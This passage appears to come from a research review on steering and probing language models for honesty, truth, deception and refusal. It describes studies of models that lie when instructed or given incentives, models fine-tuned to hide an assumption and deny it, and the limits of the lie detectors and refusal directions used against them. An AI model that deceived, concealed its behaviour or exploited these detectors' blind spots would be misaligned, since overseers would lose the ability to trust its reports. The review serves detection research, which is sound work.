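One reason for the poor steering may be that researchers choose features by what activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. For each feature, they first multiplied its atom by the model's token vectors to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then computed two scores:

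- The **input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20.
- The **output score** measures how much the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens rises when the feature is amplified after the neutral opening "In my experience,", with an adjustment for rank.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One early feature responded to the word "primary", but strong steering with it only made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A late feature with an input score of zero made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

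Steering with autoencoder features worked better after Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the average steering score at two layers of Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 and from 0.39 to 0.47, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered scores are about three times the 0.19 and 0.14 that autoencoder features had previously scored on AxBench, but part of that gain was already present in Arad and colleagues' run without the filter. The filtered average also covers only the features that passed. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

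*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) likewise found, in tests covering several tasks and methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, so detection and control are at least partly related.

These scores would need changing for honesty, because an output feature for hair promotes the word "hair", but no list of 20 tokens makes an answer honest. Choosing features by their effect also doesn't guarantee that steering will be selective. When Mueller and colleagues selected features by their estimated influence on the last-layer probes, steering had much larger effects but was slightly less selective.

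### Gradients for intervention

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of building a direction for a concept chosen in advance, using 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. A typical contrast is between "she" and "he" in the same sentence. One method averages the difference between the activations at the two words. Another averages the difference between two *gradients*, which describe how small changes in the activation before the word would affect the model's error in predicting "she" and in predicting "he". A third uses gradients with respect to the model's weights and changes the weights instead of the activations.

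Averages of activations detected the concepts best, but weight gradients were strongest for intervention, measured by the change in the probability of the intended word. Activation gradients had about twice the effect of activation averages, so most of the gradients' advantage didn't depend on editing weights. The advantage largely disappeared when Drechsel and Herbold used all layers together instead of choosing a good one.

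Timing may contribute to the difference. The activations for "she" and "he" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model writes it. Gradients are available at that earlier position. Drechsel and Herbold tested this with autoencoder features, which can be selected at either position. Selecting them before the word raised the average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below the effect of the gradient methods.

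Steering can have a large effect on the intended word and still change other concepts. A gradient gives the direction in which a small step of fixed length changes the output most. In the honesty example, if later layers extract the traits exactly, the gradient of honesty points along w, not a. A step of length 1 along w raises honesty by 1.25, while the same step along a raises it by only 1 but leaves tone unchanged. Drechsel and Herbold limited the general damage to the model's predictions but didn't measure changes in other concepts, so their results are more about the strength of steering than about its selectivity.

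### Testing a probe by steering with it

If adding an honesty probe's weights to a model's activations doesn't make the model more honest, that is weak evidence against the probe, because Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness detectors were excellent but steered poorly. If the model does become more honest, the probe may still track a mixture such as a + b, which also makes answers more hedged.

Converting the probe's weights into an activation pattern before steering would be a fairer test. But for the best linear classifier, that pattern is just the difference in means, which the researcher could have calculated from the labelled activations without training a probe. Successful steering would then show something about the dataset but very little about the probe's weights.

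A more informative test is to change one trait at a time and measure how the probe's score changes. The researcher could rewrite answers so that only their tone changes, or steer tone at an earlier layer with a vector shown not to affect honesty. A good honesty probe's score should stay the same in both cases, and it should change when honesty changes but tone doesn't. Adding the tone vector at the probe's layer would be pointless, because the change in score would just be the dot product of the tone vector and the probe's vector.

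Testing a steering vector by using it as a detector has similar problems. A vector that changes only honesty can have a low AUROC if another trait causes more of the variation along it, as in the example with stronger tone. A high AUROC doesn't rule out side effects either, since w sorts answers perfectly but makes them blunter when added. To check whether a steering vector changes only honesty, researchers also have to measure other traits in the steered answers, including tone, compliance and refusal rate.

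## Whether honesty is one trait or several

Checking whether a vector changes honesty and nothing else makes sense only if honesty is one thing. If a model computes several variables that people all call honesty, there is no single honesty direction for any amount of data to identify. Some researchers have found several directions for truth and deception, while others have used a single vector to make a model more honest in very different situations. Both findings can be right, because one vector can influence several variables at once.

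### Truth, belief, lying and deception

Suppose a user asks a model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Five things can vary:

- Truth is whether the statement in question is true.
- Belief is whether the model takes it to be true. Researchers usually infer this from the model's answers in a neutral setting, where it has no reason to say anything else.
- Agreement is whether the model's answer matches its belief. This is honesty in the sense of Zou and colleagues.
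- Intent to deceive is whether the model is trying to make someone believe something false.
- Obedience is whether the model is following an instruction to be honest.

The table gives a case in which each pair comes apart.

| Pair | Case |
|---|---|
| Truth and belief | The model has picked up a common misconception. |
| Truth and agreement | The model repeats the misconception sincerely. |
| Truth and intent | A sales assistant lists a car's real strengths so that the buyer will assume it has no faults. |
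| Truth and obedience | Told to be honest, the model gives its best guess, which is wrong. |
| Belief and agreement | The model doesn't believe that Sydney is the capital, and says so. |
| Belief and intent | Two models know about the car's faults, but only one tries to hide them. |
| Belief and obedience | The model knows the capital whether it follows the instruction or ignores it. |
| Agreement and intent | In a game of "Wrong Answers Only", the model says Sydney without trying to fool anyone. |
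| Agreement and obedience | Nobody mentions honesty, and the model says what it believes anyway. |
| Intent and obedience | Told to state only what it believes, the model complies but picks facts that mislead. |

Definitions of lying combine these in different ways. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts as a lie any false statement by a model that demonstrably "knows" the truth. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require a false statement that the model believes to be false, and note that everyday usage also requires an intent to deceive. The answers in the wrong-answers game that Gupta and colleagues used are lies under the first two definitions but not in everyday usage.

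Belief is the hardest of the five to establish. Cooney and colleagues consider a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case, but it would write the same sentence in all three. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites the further complication that a model could deceive by switching to an ignorant persona, even though "no persona is ever lying".

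### Truth directions that depend on wording and layer

Early truth probes often failed on negated sentences. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this failure in *Truth is Universal*. They found that truth occupies a plane in activation space, which one can write as

h ≈ τ·g + τ·p·q + other terms

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a truth direction that reverses under negation. The vector q represents the same kind of interaction as c in the example of honesty and tone.

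Training a probe only on affirmative sentences gives the direction g + q. If g and q are perpendicular and q is longer than g, the probe gives a true negated sentence a negative score, |g|² − |q|², and so classifies it as false. Training on both kinds of sentence recovers g. A classifier built this way correctly detected 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. However, Bürger acknowledged in an online discussion that g might be a combination of other features.

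*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on affirmative sentences about cities gave almost completely inverted results on negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and the general direction explained more after that. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the plane as a stage in the model's processing. They also found limits to the general direction. The truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers, and instructing the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

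*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that general and specialised truth directions coexist. Its probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic and ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies and on lies in settings that invert what the listener expects. The specialised directions steered the models more effectively than the general ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites.

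Most of this evidence is about whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. A model could have one direction for truth and several for lying, or the reverse.

### Probes for 16 kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* makes the strongest case for separate deception detectors. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They fitted a probe to each pair on Gemma-2-9B and tested the probes on ten datasets.

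A probe fitted on general honest and deceptive prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on questions that pressure a model to lie when it has the correct information.

Picking the best of 16 probes after seeing their scores would produce some gain by luck alone. To check for this, the team chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first in 45% of trials, compared with 6% expected by chance. The differences between probes are therefore real, but a probe can score highest for reasons unrelated to its type of deception.

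A more direct test used 16 artificial datasets, one per type. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected from random ranking. Many probes did well on several of the datasets, and the scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the 16 probes draw on a smaller number of directions.

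They also think these directions represent an *intent* to deceive, because changing the system prompt affected the probes far more than changing the facts did. But the system prompt also determines the label, so the probes may detect the instruction instead. In a control experiment for *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value, true or false, and probes could still identify which instruction came before them.

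One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples raises the same question. A system prompt tells the model to act as a company spokesperson and protect the firm's reputation, but the model answers a question about product safety truthfully. The general probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. The team suggests that the general probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the probe would be sensitive to whether the model obeys its instructions.

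The data for separate types of dishonesty are also uneven. *AgentDecept* (2026) fitted probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in AI agents. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but most of the positive examples were falsification, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the other two types. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read a Gemini model's transcripts. The probes could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but had no access to the Gemini model's intentions.

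### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Researchers usually obtain lies by instructing a model to lie, but a monitor also has to catch lies that nobody requested. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector ranked the deceptive response above the truthful response to the same example 90% to 100% of the time when the deception was instructed, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. Many of the spontaneous responses misled by omission or selective framing, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response, so some of the detector's apparent errors may be due to doubtful labels.

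Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two settings in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a relevant fact and a question about it. The instructed prompts told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate something or to omit the fact. The spontaneous prompts gave the model an incentive to deceive but no such instruction, and another model judged whether it deceived.

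| Probe fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse, but the instructed vector was usually better for steering. On prompts that told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed vector lowered the average fabrication score from 92.8 to 6.9 out of 100, while subtracting the spontaneous vector lowered it to 37.8. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed vector raised the score from 6.2 to 84.8, while adding the spontaneous vector raised it to 45.9. For omission on spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous vector had a slightly stronger effect.

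Over the response tokens, the two directions had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Luikham infers that the directions share a component, and suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces while instructed deception is more explicit.

A single deception direction with a confounder would produce much the same pattern. Let a be deception and b the effect of an instruction to deceive. Both are always present in instructed deception, so the instructed data give a + b, while the spontaneous data give a. The direction a still detects instructed deception, but a + b does worse on spontaneous deception because it picks up noise along b and its cut-off is in the wrong place. As a steering vector, a + b may be stronger, because it also makes the model behave as if someone had told it to deceive. If a and b are perpendicular,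 a cosine of 0.519 between a and a + b means b is about 1.6 times as long as a.

Two further results fit this explanation. Luikham fitted classifiers on instructed data to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. When applied to spontaneous responses, they recognised 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications, possibly because most deceptive responses lacked something the classifiers relied on. Removing the direction that separated the two settings also increased the cosine between the deception directions. Neither result rules out two partly separate kinds of deception.

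### Several refusal directions with similar effects

Research on refusal has gone through a similar debate. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one difference-in-means vector was both necessary and sufficient for refusing harmful requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every vector of the form

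r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular and no λ is negative. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) likewise found several perpendicular directions that change a model's judgements of truth.

A cone of effective steering vectors doesn't prove that a trait has several parts, because vectors that differ only in components that don't affect the outputs have the same effect, even if they are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that removing one of two perpendicular directions from the activations can weaken the other in later layers. They therefore searched for directions where removing one leaves the expression of the other almost unchanged at every layer. They found several, and removing more of them together had a larger effect, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than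 a cone is.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request, such as unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The style of refusal differed, for example in whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. After the safety direction was removed, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Someone who measured only how often adding a direction produced a refusal would have missed these differences and concluded that refusal was one trait.

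Refusing a request is also different from judging it harmful, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* showed in 2025. Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers distinguished the two by asking the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged, since a vector that only promotes negative replies would also produce "No".

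### One honesty vector in four settings

The best evidence for a single usable direction comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts that differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They fitted a linear probe to the model's own answers and used its normalised weights as the steering direction.

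One of their methods changes an activation only if its score along v is below the probe's cut-off m:

h′ = h + (t − v·h)v if v·h < m

This raises the score to a target t typical of honest answers. A second method moves the activation towards its mirror image across the cut-off, so activations near the cut-off change only slightly. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Setting | Measure | Without the vector | First method | Mirror method |
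|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, a test of lying under pressure | Honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must lie | Wins for the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Model fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Honesty score on MASK | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In the fourth setting, an investigator tried to uncover behaviour that a fine-tuned model had learned to hide. The investigator succeeded in about 80% to 90% of cases with the new vector, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

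The transfer shows that the vector affects something relevant in all four settings, which would be surprising if the vector reflected only the training scenarios. But the transfer doesn't show that the settings share a single honesty variable. Frankness, willingness to confess and obedience to an honesty instruction change together in the training pairs, so the vector may combine them, and such a combination could improve all four results.

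The same direction is not specific to honesty when used as a detector. On Llama, the activations for ordinary text from general capability tests fell near or below the cut-off under which the probe classifies activations as dishonest. The first method therefore altered ordinary answers and made the model less capable. This makes the 95% in *Among Us* hard to interpret, since impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. The 80% for the mirror method is more convincing because that method preserved capabilities better.

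Herbster and colleagues also infer from the fine-tuned model that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. But the old vector could still work well if the direction had rotated somewhat. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, 71% of the old vector's length would still lie along the new direction.

### The "Did you lie?" probe

Cooney and colleagues tested whether lie detection transfers, using models whose beliefs they had tried to verify. Their probe reads the activation when a model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Did you lie in the last message?" In the training data, system prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Honest and lying models may therefore both answer "no", so the probe can't rely on that word alone.

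They compared this probe with a probe fitted on honest and deceptive instructions, a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions, and a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. When prompts asked models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

The team then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. For example, one model assumes that the user is a woman, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The assumption appears in its written reasoning. The team also checked whether the assumption carried over to tasks outside the training examples.

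| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe fitted on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy averages the detection rates for lies and honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The detector that reads the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

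To find out why the others failed, the researchers prompted the original model with a description of the hidden behaviour from the gender example. The "Did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later failure. The other two were already near chance, so the type of lie was enough to make them fail. A "Did you lie?" probe also did poorly in some of von Klinski and colleagues' role-play tests, which involved no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only reason such probes fail.

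### An experiment to separate several traits from a confounder

A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because honesty is two traits, or because it is one trait mixed with a confounder. Suppose lies of one kind move activations along a direction a₁, and lies of another kind move them along a perpendicular direction a₂. A probe fitted on the first kind then has an AUROC of 0.5 on the second. The AUROC is also 0.5 if a single honesty direction is mixed with tone, as in the original example, and honest answers hedge in the first setting but are blunt in the second.

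A result well below 0.5 is more informative. If the traits were perpendicular, the probe would score about 0.5, whereas a confounder that accompanies honesty in one dataset and dishonesty in the other can invert the probe's predictions. But two traits whose directions have a negative cosine would also invert them.

A better experiment would first establish what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if the model always gives the same answer. It then adds a hint that pressures the model to switch answers. The researcher would collect fabrications, omissions and honest answers in this way. For each kind of deception, the honest and deceptive answers would need the same mix of tone, role and instruction.

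The researcher would then fit a difference in means for each kind and test it, unchanged, on the other. The table gives the AUROCs that the two explanations predict when noise is negligible.

| Test | One trait and a confounder | Two perpendicular traits |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe on the other kind | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probe from balanced data on the other kind | 1 | 0.5 |
| One probe fitted on balanced data of both kinds | 1 | 1 |
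| New probe for the second kind, after removing the first kind's direction | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row shows that a general probe can succeed even if honesty is two traits. In that case, the direction a₁ + a₂ detects both kinds of deception perfectly. *The Geometry of Lies* reports Ying and colleagues' finding that a probe fitted on several settings together did about as well as the best probe from a single setting. This result is consistent with honesty being either one trait or two.

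A steering test could add causal evidence. The researcher would steer the model with the fabrication vector on prompts that invite omission, and look for an outcome that distinguishes the two explanations, as the question about harm did for refusal. Real results will probably fall between the columns, with a shared part and a specific part. An unknown confounder could also remain after the balancing and look like a second trait.

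### A subspace or a set of tests

If the results do fall between the columns, a subspace is a more natural target than a direction. It could contain a general honesty direction and others for particular kinds of lie, as Ying and colleagues propose, and identifying it would not require a unique set of axes. But a subspace that included every direction that has ever detected a lie would be too broad to be useful, because it would also include tone, role-play and obedience. Balanced data are therefore as necessary for finding a subspace as for finding a direction.

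The alternative is to specify what a detector or steering vector must do. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which deceptions matter to them, fit probes for those and test the probes on matching examples. This approach fits what Cooney and colleagues call the weak hope for lie detection, that it will be one useful auditing tool among many. A probe could serve that purpose even if it tracks something correlated with lying rather than lying itself.

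Cooney and colleagues' strong hope is to support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence. Tests can justify that confidence only if they cover the kind of deception that a model with a hidden goal would use. Cooney and colleagues judge current detectors far from this standard. They also point out that the approach is circular, because labelling such a test correctly requires some other way of finding out what the model believes.
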